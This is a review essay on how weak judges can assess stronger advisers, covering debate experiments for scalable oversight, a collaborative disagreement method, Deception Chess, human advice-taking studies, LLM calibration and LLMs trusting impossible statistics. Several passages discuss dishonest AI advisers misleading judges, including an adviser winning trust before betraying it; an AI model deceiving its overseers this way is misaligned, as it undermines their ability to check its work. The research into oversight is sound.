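In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both advantages. Their judges could see the whole problem, and no debater had to defend an answer it rejected. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debates, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

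Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most of the solutions are correct. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked something out for themselves instead of repeating what the advisers said.

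| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy | Judge checked for itself, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
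| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two differences could easily be chance. The first difference fell to 7.3 points when the judge got simpler instructions, so the gains on the other three pairings range from about 7 to 16 points.

Two conditions separated the pairings where debate helped from those where it didn't. First, the critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution. In the pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better at this than the judge, although the stronger model still solved more problems. Second, the judge had to treat the critic's objection as something to check. The gpt-oss judge checked much less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement as if it were testimony.

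Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample and that the three successes involved the most capable models.

When debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, lowering the rate of such approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points. A lone adviser makes a judge more inclined to agree whether or not the solution is right, and in the programming tests a second lone adviser didn't close the gap with debate. The judge still lacked a specific reason to object, such as an input that made the program fail.

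In the successful pairings, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the critic's first statement agreed with judges who saw the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on several rounds of argument to narrow a dispute down to something the judge can check. These judges could check an objection when they first heard it. Several rounds might matter more for a judge who couldn't, and Elasky and colleagues didn't test whether multiple rounds are useful in training.

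On the successful pairings, the judges' scores were also within three points of the critic's own. The critic's mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong solutions, so debate did little to correct them. A good critic can raise a judge to roughly the critic's level, but these results show no sign that a judge can do much better than that.

### Letting the advisers settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues think that making advisers compete is the wrong approach when the judge is weak. In their method, two AI advisers look for the premise or step that makes them disagree. After each exchange, each adviser either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and then the judge chooses an answer.

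Jiang and colleagues collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two advisers disagreed and exactly one of them was right. They compared several ways for two weak models to judge them:

| How the judge decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading two independent cases | 57.0% |
| After the advisers try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
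| By always following the better adviser | 64.6% |

On every question, one of the two advisers was right, so a judge could have scored about 50% by tossing a coin to choose between them. Debate did no better. The last row, added for comparison, comes from the advisers' own scores. A judge could follow that policy only if she already knew which adviser was better.

The new method gives the judge little to do. The advisers agreed on 607 questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, adopted their answer on all but two. The method's success therefore depended on how often the advisers persuaded each other of the right answer rather than a wrong one. One pair did this well, and their judges did slightly better than the better adviser alone. With the other pair, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, judges did worse than if they had read two independent cases.

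This explains why weak judges gained most. With GPT-4o and Claude, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better than after a debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. A stronger judge can learn from an argument that a weak one can't follow, and loses that benefit if the advisers settle the matter first.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are competent and cooperative, and say that a dishonest one would do about as much harm in a debate as in their method. That seems too generous to their method. If a dishonest adviser persuades the honest one, a judge who accepts nearly every agreement will accept the lie. In a debate, the honest adviser at least has to keep objecting.

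### Persuasion without knowledge

Goldman warned novices not to mistake a polished debater for a knowledgeable one, and AI models have made the problem worse. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

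Persuasiveness is evidence of knowledge only if true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. Suppose a source can convince a judge of 90% of the true claims it argues for and 80% of the false ones. If she first thought a claim was equally likely to be true or false, being convinced should raise her confidence only from 50% to 53%. She will probably feel much surer than that, because being convinced means feeling sure.

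Debate is supposed to solve this by giving both sides the same skill, so that only the truth can give one side an advantage. But if skill matters much more than truth, the judge's choice between two equally skilled debaters will be close to random. Irving and colleagues saw several ways this could happen. The judge may already believe a falsehood that one side starts from, and people tend to judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion. They suggested using a majority vote of several judges, or choosing and training judges who are less prone to these errors.

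A contest with only a winner and a loser can encourage the losing side to take risks. A Go player who is behind may start a large, risky fight, because losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. A debater who is arguing honestly but losing has the same reason to try something misleading. Scoring each side instead of declaring a winner would make this less tempting, but the judge would have to decide how much better one case was than the other.

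### Choosing among liars at chess

Chess players have benefited from advisers that disagree. *Playing Chess With the Devil* discusses tournaments in which people played with the help of computer programs, none of which was designed to make them lose. At least until recently, these teams made better moves than the programs alone, even though the programs were stronger players than the humans. This was partly because the human could choose when two programs recommended different moves.

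In *Deception Chess*, Zane describes a game he organised in 2023 between Alex, a weak player, and a computer program that was probably better than Alex. Alex had three stronger advisers and knew that some were dishonest, but not which ones. Zane was honest, while Adam and aphyer wanted Alex to lose.

Alex was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and Zane put the program at about 1,200 to 1,300. A player 400 points behind would normally score about one point in eleven games, but Alex won. He picked good moves from the advice without finding out whom to trust, and at the end he gave a 70% chance that aphyer was the honest adviser.

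He managed this by judging the moves instead of the advisers. He found it much easier to recognize a good move than to think of one, and the advisers showed him many good moves he would have missed. When all three recommended the same move, he reasonably took that as a strong sign that it was good, since one of them had to be the honest adviser.

Knowing that there were liars also made Alex reject good advice. Late in the game, Zane recommended giving up a strong position for a simpler one that he thought was winning, and everyone found this suspicious. Earlier, Zane had recommended a queen move that Adam also seemed to favour. Aphyer made up a worry that the queen could get trapped, so Alex played something safer. A computer analysis later showed that the queen could in fact have been trapped. Aphyer's lie had saved Alex from a possibly decisive mistake and made him trust Aphyer more.

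This is weak evidence about advisers who know vastly more than the judge. The advisers were only moderately better than Alex. They were good enough to be useful but could not tell when their own lies were true. The program also played worse than they expected, and Zane never organised more than two games. Aphyer had planned to give honest advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him. He thinks he could quite likely have done it if the program had held out for another fifteen moves.

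## How people and AI models read an adviser's confidence

Alex's advisers in the chess game could sound as sure as they liked without penalty. Most advice comes with some sign of confidence, such as a percentage, a firm tone or a page of statistics. A judge who can't check the advice may rely on that sign instead. Psychologists have studied how people respond to such signs for decades, and researchers have recently begun running similar experiments on AI models.

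### How far people move towards advice

People usually give advice less weight than they should, however confident it is. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 Israeli students to date 15 historical events. He then showed them each question again with another student's estimate beside their own, and let them revise. They earned a bonus for accuracy. He measured the influence of the advice as

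weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a student gives to advice runs from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). In Yaniv's sample question, a student thinks that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and an adviser says 1830. The average weight in the study was 0.27, which would move this student's estimate to 1885. Yaniv calculated that the best weights would have averaged 0.44, which would move it to 1872, three years from the correct date of 1869.

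The students had no good reason to favour their own estimates, since the advisers' were slightly more accurate on average. Yaniv's explanation is that people know their own reasons for an opinion but not the adviser's, so their own opinion seems better supported.

This made the students only slightly less accurate. Even their small adjustments cut their average error from 56 years to 45, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut it by only a few per cent more. But their advisers were other students. If a source is always right, a judge who gives its answers a weight of 0.27 keeps 73% of her original error.

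People may also weigh advice by how close it is to their own estimate. In another of Yaniv's experiments, with 48 students, the better-informed half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate and only 0.17 to advice far from it. The less informed half gave close and distant advice about the same weight. It is sensible for a well-informed student to be suspicious of a distant estimate from another student, because her own is more likely to be near the truth. But that suspicion is a bad habit when she consults a source that knows far more than she does, because the source will be most useful where its answers are furthest from hers.

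In four earlier studies, reported in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people form opinions of advisers quickly, and that an adviser may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. People could tell good advice from poor, but they discounted both.

This asymmetry needn't be a bias, because when most advisers are right most of the time, a mistake is more informative than a success. Suppose a good adviser is right 90% of the time and a poor one 60%. A correct answer multiplies the odds that an adviser is good by only 1.5, but a wrong answer divides them by four.

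### Two advisers with the same record

Yaniv's students saw estimates with no sign of how sure each adviser was. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, included advisers' confidence in three experiments. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities.

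Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) describes experiments in which students compared two advisers who had predicted the direction of 24 stocks. Both advisers got the same number right, but two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. They also thought he knew more, and in the last experiment his confidence affected how many correct predictions they believed he had made.

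This preference can lead to choosing the worse forecaster. Suppose both advisers are right about 16 of the 24 stocks. An adviser who gives every prediction a 67% chance of being right has a Brier score of 0.22. If the other gives every prediction a 95% chance, his score is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50%.

Both advisers are right equally often, so someone who only wants to know which stocks will rise loses nothing by hiring the overconfident one. The overconfidence hurts her when she decides how much to invest. She might risk a small part of her savings on a stock if the adviser is 67% confident it will rise, but most of them if the adviser is 95% confident.

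Price and Stone call the students' shortcut a confidence heuristic, meaning that people assume a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. In everyday life, this assumption is often reasonable. A friend who says she is certain the shop shuts at six is usually a better guide than one who thinks it might. But the heuristic is easy to exploit, because an adviser who knows nothing can also claim to be certain.

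### When the mistakes come out

A confident adviser loses more credibility than a hesitant one when people can see that he was wrong. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues on how people judge witnesses. In one, 48 students read a courtroom transcript in which the key witness either was absolutely sure of her testimony or admitted she was uncertain. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when she made no mistakes, but less credible when she was wrong about what time a thief had left the victim's room.

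In the other experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They found the confident witness more credible at first, but preferred the uncertain one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) conclude in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* that people infer how well a witness's confidence matches her accuracy.

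In a later paper, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney suggest that this fits with the confidence heuristic because people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about the particular person, and then go by the evidence.

This doesn't fully explain Price and Stone's result, because their students could apparently find out how often each adviser was right. The difference may be the effort required. One glaring mistake by a witness is easy to notice, but a student would have to keep count across 24 stocks to notice that an adviser who said 95% was right only two-thirds of the time.

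In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested this by controlling how easily people could learn that an adviser was wrong. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant had one of four fictional advisers, who had supposedly seen full-body pictures. The adviser was right about either all or none of the first five strangers, and was either about 95% sure or about 30% sure. Participants learned the true weight after each answer and rated their adviser's credibility from 1 to 5 at the end.

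| Adviser | Average credibility rating |
|---|---|
| Sure and right | 4.00 |
| Unsure and right | 3.67 |
| Unsure and wrong | 2.84 |
| Sure and wrong | 2.23 |

These ratings fit the evidence well. If an adviser's 95% confidence were accurate, he would be wrong five times in a row about once in three million tries, so five mistakes in a row show that he is overconfident. The participants also penalised the unsure but correct adviser a little, though not significantly in a second study. Their behaviour depended mainly on accuracy. They gave a weight of 0.84 to advice from the accurate advisers and 0.54 to advice from the inaccurate ones, and the advisers' confidence made no clear difference.

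### When nobody reports the mistakes

In their second study, with 377 participants, Sah and colleagues told only some of them how accurate their adviser was. Those who got this feedback behaved much like the participants in the first study. Those who got no feedback gave a weight of 0.93 to advice from confident advisers and 0.60 to advice from unsure ones. Accuracy made no difference, with weights of 0.77 for accurate advisers and 0.79 for inaccurate ones. They also gave both kinds the same average rating for accuracy.

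They could check the advice against each photograph, but this evidence was weak. The inaccurate advisers in the first study had been wrong by two to four ten-pound intervals, and few people can tell from a face whether someone weighs 150 pounds or 180.

The participants rated a confident adviser with an unknown record 3.54, well below the 4.41 that others gave a confident adviser they knew to be accurate. But they followed his advice just as closely as the others followed the accurate adviser's.

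A third group could buy feedback. Each purchase cost one lottery ticket, and a participant could win at most two per photograph, so refusing wasn't obviously a mistake. A confident adviser made participants less likely to buy, with 35% buying feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure adviser. Among participants who never bought any, confident advisers were about twice as persuasive as unsure ones, with weights of 0.83 and 0.42. Among buyers, the two were about equally persuasive, with weights of 0.67 and 0.68. Since participants chose whether to buy, this comparison doesn't prove that the feedback made the difference.

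So people follow a bad adviser more closely when he sounds confident, and they are less likely to check whether his advice was any good. A judge can avoid the second problem by deciding which answers to check before she hears how sure the source is.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflect regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself is very certain. This makes sense, because someone who is 99% sure of next year's share price doesn't understand how unpredictable share prices are. But people can only judge advisers this way if they know how predictable the subject is, and a source could learn to express moderate confidence to seem more expert.

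### Recognising someone better than oneself

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Justin Kruger and David Dunning, 1999) reports an experiment suggesting that the people who most need to recognise superior work are the worst at it. They may therefore struggle to rely less on an adviser's confidence by looking at the work itself.

They gave 84 Cornell students a grammar test and asked how well they had done compared with the others. The lowest-scoring quarter were at the 10th percentile on average but put their scores at about the 61st. Some weeks later, 17 of these students and 19 from the highest-scoring quarter came back to mark five other students' tests, chosen to cover the full range of scores. They then saw their own tests again and reassessed themselves.

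The weak students had now seen work much better than theirs, but they didn't lower their estimates. The strong students, who had underestimated themselves, raised theirs after seeing the other tests. The weak students were also worse markers. The correlation between their marks and the true scores was 0.37, compared with 0.66 for the strong students.

People who judge others' answers by their own knowledge are using a fallible answer key. A student who thinks that "between you and I" is correct will mark "between you and me" as a mistake, and will think a classmate who writes the correct form knows less grammar than she does. Seeing better tests than her own gives her no reason to revise her opinion of herself, because by her key they contain errors that hers doesn't.

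Dunning extended the argument in a 2015 review of how people and groups judge expertise. He argued that people are better at picking out the worst performers than the best. They can recognize an answer worse than their own using what they already know, but recognizing a better one requires knowledge they lack. An exceptional person can therefore seem merely eccentric to the people around her.

Yaniv's results seem to point the other way, because his less knowledgeable students gave more weight to advice. But they may have been aware of their ignorance. Someone who has no idea when the Suez Canal opened knows she is guessing, whereas someone who has learned a false rule of grammar thinks she knows the answer. A judge who realises she is ignorant may be much easier to help than one with false beliefs.

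### Is the effect a statistical artefact?

Critics have long argued that Kruger and Dunning's best-known finding, that low scorers overestimate themselves, is partly an artefact of the analysis. Suppose people have no insight into their own ability, and everyone guesses that they are at about the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter are really at the 12th or 13th percentile on average, so they overestimate themselves by more than 50 points. The top quarter are at the 87th or 88th and underestimate themselves by more than 20. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though the best students know no more about their own ability than the worst.

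Luck in the test makes the pattern stronger. Some people score in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day, so their self-assessments, which reflect many better days, look inflated. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made both points in 2002. In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores, using methods that avoid the problem, and found little sign that low scorers were especially bad at judging themselves.

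Dunning and his colleagues replied that when they corrected for luck in the tests, the gap shrank but didn't disappear. In 2021, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths tested thousands of people on grammar and logic and compared several mathematical models of how people judged their own performance. In the model that fitted the results best, low scorers were less able to tell which of their answers were right.

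A 2025 study of chess players by Patrick Heck and colleagues largely avoids the problem of luck, because tournament players have public ratings based on their results, often over many years. The 3,388 players in the study claimed on average that their true strength was 89 points above their rating. A player who is 89 points stronger than her opponent should score about five points for every three the opponent scores. The lowest-rated players exaggerated most, and the top players were about right. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve.

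One unlucky test probably doesn't explain this. Some ratings lag behind players who are improving, but if that were the explanation, most of the overconfident players would later have reached the ratings they claimed. The chess study therefore supports the view that weaker players misjudge themselves more, though it doesn't show why. Oddly, the chess players still didn't believe their own ratings after an average of nearly two decades of results, even though participants in the adviser experiments quickly stopped believing in an adviser after seeing him fail five times.

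The dispute matters less here because it concerns how people judge themselves, while someone assessing a source that knows more than they do has to judge another party. The most relevant finding from 1999 is that weak students were worse at marking other people's tests, which the objection about inflated self-ratings doesn't explain. But the finding comes from only 36 students and one subject, so it deserves less confidence than Dunning's general argument has received.

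### What people hear when an AI explains itself

An AI language model can be much less sure of an answer than it sounds. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability. Researchers can read these probabilities, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse users judge the answers as a result, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

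Participants judged answers from three models: GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o, which answered trivia questions. The questions were chosen so that the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and as a result the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most lacked the knowledge to answer the exam questions themselves, so they had to rely on the explanation.

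Participants overestimated how often the models were right. The models' own probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than participants did, so those probabilities contained useful information about likely mistakes that the explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations at three different lengths, opening with words that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, participants' beliefs moved closer to the truth, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two experiments had 301 participants in total.

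The models are now very old, but the main finding is about readers, who treat a long, fluent explanation as a sign of knowledge. Newer models can produce as much fluent explanation as anyone wants. The developer has to fix this by making the confidence a model expresses match its probabilities. A user who sees only the words can't tell whether the developer has done this.

The probabilities also need to be well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that commercially available models are overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A judge would mostly want to consult a superior source on hard questions, where its stated confidence is likely to be most inflated. Models that reason before they answer gave more nuanced estimates.

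People can also find an adviser convincing without doing what it recommends. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a charitable donation with an AI model or a human, or got no advice. They judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, and in the chat logs it gave more facts and justified its recommendations more often. But donations didn't differ between the groups. This held even among participants who thought they were talking to a human, so distrust of machines alone doesn't explain the result.

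This result seems to conflict with Hackenburg's finding that AI was better than professional canvassers at raising money, but an adviser who helps someone think through a donation may have much less effect than one who is trying to get it. The model in the advice experiment also behaved differently in conversation than it did alone. When the researchers asked it directly what to do with the £97 at stake, it gave everything to charity 20 times out of 20, but users judged its advice to be more sycophantic than a human's. High ratings for trustworthiness are poor evidence that people will follow a source's advice, and no evidence that people should follow it.

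### How AI models treat an adviser

AI models increasingly act as judges themselves, for example when they combine reports that disagree. They can make the opposite mistake from Yaniv's students.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared a model's changes of mind with those of an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule. The model answered a question and then received advice from a source with a stated accuracy. Suppose the model is 70% sure of one of two answers and a source with 80% accuracy picks the other. The odds in favour of the model's answer should fall from 7:3 to 7:12, leaving it about 37% sure. In the experiments, the model lost too much confidence because it gave contradicting advice about twice the weight it deserved, even after the researchers allowed for a separate tendency to become more confident when it could see its earlier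 answer.

People gave advice too little weight, and this model gave contrary advice too much. The two results are only loosely comparable because Yaniv's students had no information about each adviser's accuracy, while the model had an exact figure.

Models also respond to who they are told is speaking. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) presented models with answers attributed to friends, experts or other AI models, and with direct conflicts between a human and an AI. Human experts influenced the models more than other AI models did. The experiments separated a source's authority from its accuracy, so the models were responding to the label. Trusting the label would be sensible if it were a reliable guide to accuracy.

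The most thorough experiment tested how models respond to a source whose claim to precision couldn't be true. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. Across more than a million trials, they varied how one source presented its estimate and how many others agreed with it.

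In some trials, the source gave a 95% confidence interval, a range meant to capture the true figure 95% of the time. The interval was only 0.06 percentage points wide, and the source said it came from a sample of 2,400. If 75% of customers stay, a correctly calculated interval from a sample of that size is about 3.5 points wide. An interval as narrow as the source's would require a sample of about eight million customers.

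All six models identified the impossible interval in 95% to 100% of cases when they reviewed the claim alone. They did much worse on a subtler error in the marketing example, where none found the specific flaw more than 23% of the time.

When the models had four sources, their ability to tell valid statistics from impossible ones hardly affected their estimates. Pradhan and Goley measured a source's influence much as Yaniv did, on a scale from 0 if the model's estimate matched the other sources to 1 if it matched the source being measured. When no other source agreed with that source, Claude Opus 4.5 gave it an average weight of 0.68 if its statistics were valid and 0.67 if they were impossible. Across all the models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did.

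Sometimes a model noticed the problem and followed the source anyway. In one trial, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst claimed 49% with an implausibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval was suspicious but decided to give the analyst significant weight. It estimated 52% to 55%, which means it gave the analyst's figure a weight of more than 0.8.

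Pradhan and Goley also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two of the models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1, to tell valid statistics from impossible ones. The classifiers usually succeeded when a model read a claim alone, even in a subject they hadn't been trained on, but did little better than chance when it read four sources together. How methodical a source sounded remained easy to detect. So when these models began to reason, they seem to have represented the style of the evidence but not whether its numbers made sense.

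Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. Pradhan and Goley then tried a checklist that named the exact errors to look for, and concluded that even this produced general scepticism instead of better judgement. Their own figures are more encouraging:

| Model | Impossible statistics, no instruction | Valid statistics, no instruction | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
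|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The gap between the weight given to valid and impossible statistics grew in every model. GPT-5.4 cut the weight of impossible statistics almost in half and barely changed the weight of valid ones, so it seems to have distinguished between them rather than just discounting more evidence overall. Pradhan and Goley are right that the larger Claude models also began to discount good evidence too much, and that OLMo and Qwen gave impossible statistics more weight than before. The checklist is also unrealistic, since a judge rarely knows in advance which error to look for. These models are no longer the strongest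 available, and newer ones may do better.

### Confidence without feedback

Neither people nor models have shown that they can track an adviser's calibration without feedback. In one sense this is impossible, since a judge who never learns what happens can't measure calibration. But she can choose a starting assumption and look for signs that it is wrong.

People and AI models both seem to assume that a source that sounds knowledgeable probably is. In the weight-guessing study, advisers who claimed to be 95% sure were far more persuasive than those who claimed to be 30% sure. In the conversations between four sources, describing a plausible method was enough to make a source that had almost no influence the most influential one. As Pradhan and Goley say, it is reasonable to give more weight to a good method, but a source can describe a good method without having used it.

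The models had better evidence of an error than the students did. The students would have had to tell from a face that an adviser was off by 30 pounds, while the models had an interval and a sample size in the same message and could have shown that the two were incompatible, but mostly didn't try. Their failure is therefore harder to excuse, but it may also be easier to fix. Models catch such errors more reliably when they read a claim alone, so a judge who uses one could have it examine each source separately before showing it what the others say. She would still have to read its objections, because all six models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed.

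## How far to defer, and what to do with an incredible claim

A judge who has checked the source and accepts that it knows more than she does must still decide how much weight to give her own opinion when the two disagree. The students Yaniv studied gave their own opinions about three-quarters of the weight, which was too much even though their advisers were only other students. The simplest alternative is for the judge to give her own opinion no weight.

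### Full deference

A judge fully defers to a source about a claim A if, for every number x,

P(A | the source's probability for A is x) = x

A judge who fully defers to a source adopts its probability for a claim as her own once she learns it. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, so does she. An honest omniscient source gives every claim a probability of 0 or 1, so a judge who fully defers to it believes everything it says.

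The philosopher Haim Gaifman used this rule to define an expert, as Roussos (2020) explains in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*. A fortune-teller is then an expert for anyone who adopts her numbers, so the definition can't help a judge find a good source. Roussos defends deference on the grounds that a judge who adopts a well-calibrated source's numbers will be well calibrated too. Real experts aren't perfectly calibrated, but a judge rarely knows in which direction they err, so she can still expect to do better with their numbers than with her own.

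She then has to bring her other beliefs into line. Suppose she thought rain had a 20% chance until her weather app said 60%. She expects to be late for work half the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it's dry. Roussos suggests that she leave those two figures alone and recalculate:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

Her chance of being late rises from 18% to 34%. This method also works for a report she had never imagined, such as a 30% chance of a hurricane in London, though she then has to work out from scratch what a hurricane would mean for her other beliefs.

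Roussos admits that deference can't handle disagreement. If one expert says 40% and another then says 30%, a judge who defers to each in turn ends up at 30%, just because the second expert spoke last.

### When the judge knows something the source doesn't

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) describes someone who trusts his weather forecaster completely but has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain. The forecaster gives rain a 5% chance. He would be foolish to adopt that figure, since she doesn't know about the seeding, but he shouldn't ignore her either. He should believe what she would believe if she knew what he knows. If she would put the chance of rain at 40% after learning about the seeding, he should too.

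Elga calls a source that deserves this treatment a guru. If X is everything the judge knows and the source doesn't, the rule is

P(A | the source's probabilities are P′) = P′(A | X)

When the judge can talk to the source, she can tell it about the clouds and ask again instead of guessing what it would think.

The two rules fit two reasons for deferring, which Hall (2004) distinguished in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*. A "database expert" deserves deference because of the information it has. An "analyst-expert" deserves it because it is "particularly good at evaluating the relevance of one proposition to another" (Hall, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance*). For example, a client may know far more about the night of the murder than the detective she hires. She wants him to tell her what her information means, and his answer will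 be poor if she leaves something out.

An omniscient source is the extreme case of a database expert. The judge has no information to add, so she never needs the second rule. But this applies only if she already knows that the source is omniscient. If it merely claims to be, she may have information that it lacks.

Elga thinks a judge should rarely defer completely, even to a good source. He would believe his forecaster if she were confident that it would snow tomorrow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Full deference rules out that conclusion because it requires the judge to adopt any opinion the source might have. Elga adds that even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because judges can't be certain that they are good at picking advisers.

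### Trusting a source without copying its numbers

Full deference also has a problem when a source is unsure of its own standing. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues call such a source modest in *Deference Done Better* (2021). Suppose the best-informed person in a room is either Ann or Bea, and the judge considers these equally likely. If it's Ann, she is 90% sure that it's her. If it's Bea, she is 80% sure that it's her. The judge wants to defer to the best-informed person, and learns that this person is 90% sure it's Ann. Only Ann would hold that opinion, so the judge can be certain that Ann is the best informed. But full deference would have the judge adopt Ann's figure of 90%, so she can't follow it.

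One repair is to adopt the opinion that the source would have if it learned that it was the best informed. Ann would then be certain too. But Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is much too lenient. Suppose instead that whichever woman is the best informed is 80% sure that the other woman is. Either would become certain if she learned which of them it was, so the repaired rule allows the judge to defer. But if the judge let the best-informed woman choose an even-money bet on which of them is the best informed, the judge would lose every time, whereas she would break even on average by choosing for herself.

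Dorst and colleagues propose that a judge defers to a source if, whatever decision she faces, she would rather make it using the source's probabilities than her own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney, but the judge would hand over only the probabilities. She would still choose according to her own goals, because a source with different goals could know everything and still choose badly for her.

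They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

the judge's estimate of X, given that the source's estimate is at least t, is at least t

So when the judge learns that the source's estimate is high, hers must be at least that high, though it needn't be the same. The condition has to cover quantities such as profits as well as claims. In one of their examples, with three possible situations, the judge ought to be confident of any claim the source is confident of. But the source would always favour a bet that wins 29 in the first situation and loses 3 or 13 in the others, while the judge expects to lose 0.26 on it. They also prove that a judge totally trusts a source exactly when she expects its estimates to be more accurate than her own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

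A judge can even trust a source in this way when she knows that some of its probabilities are off. The LessWrong post *local trust* makes this point with an overconfident adviser called Alice. Suppose, with invented figures, that Alice forecasts rain for 100 days:

| Alice's forecast | Days | Wet days |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 40 |
| 75% | 20 | 14 |
| 10% | 40 | 2 |

When Alice says 75%, it rains only 70% of the time. Suppose that each morning the judge can pay $72 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. If the judge buys every day, she loses $1,600. If she lets Alice decide, she buys on the 60 days when Alice says 75% or 95%, and makes $1,080. So she should let Alice decide, even though she wouldn't believe Alice's 75%. With these figures, the same is true of any other bet on rain. If the judge could see each forecast before deciding, she could do slightly better by skipping the 75%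 days, which lose her $40 in total.

### Authority or adviser

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks a judge should believe what an authority believes and also set aside her own reasons about the question, because the authority's belief gives her a reason that replaces them. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2017) explains this view, which adapts Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry. He still knows he's in a hurry, but he leaves it out of the decision.

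Zagzebski offers two ways to justify treating someone as an authority. After thinking as carefully as she can, the judge may conclude that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out herself. Or she may conclude that a belief she adopts this way is more likely to survive her careful reflection.

Raz's main argument is that when an authority has a better track record than the judge, she will make fewer mistakes by always following it than by just giving its view extra weight, unless she has special insight into when it is wrong. Suppose she is right on 70 of every 100 yes-or-no questions and the authority on 90, with independent errors. They disagree on 34, and the authority is right on 27 of those. If she always follows it, she will be right 90% of the time. If she gives it extra weight but still sides with herself in half of the disagreements,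 with no special insight into which ones, she will be right only 80% of the time.

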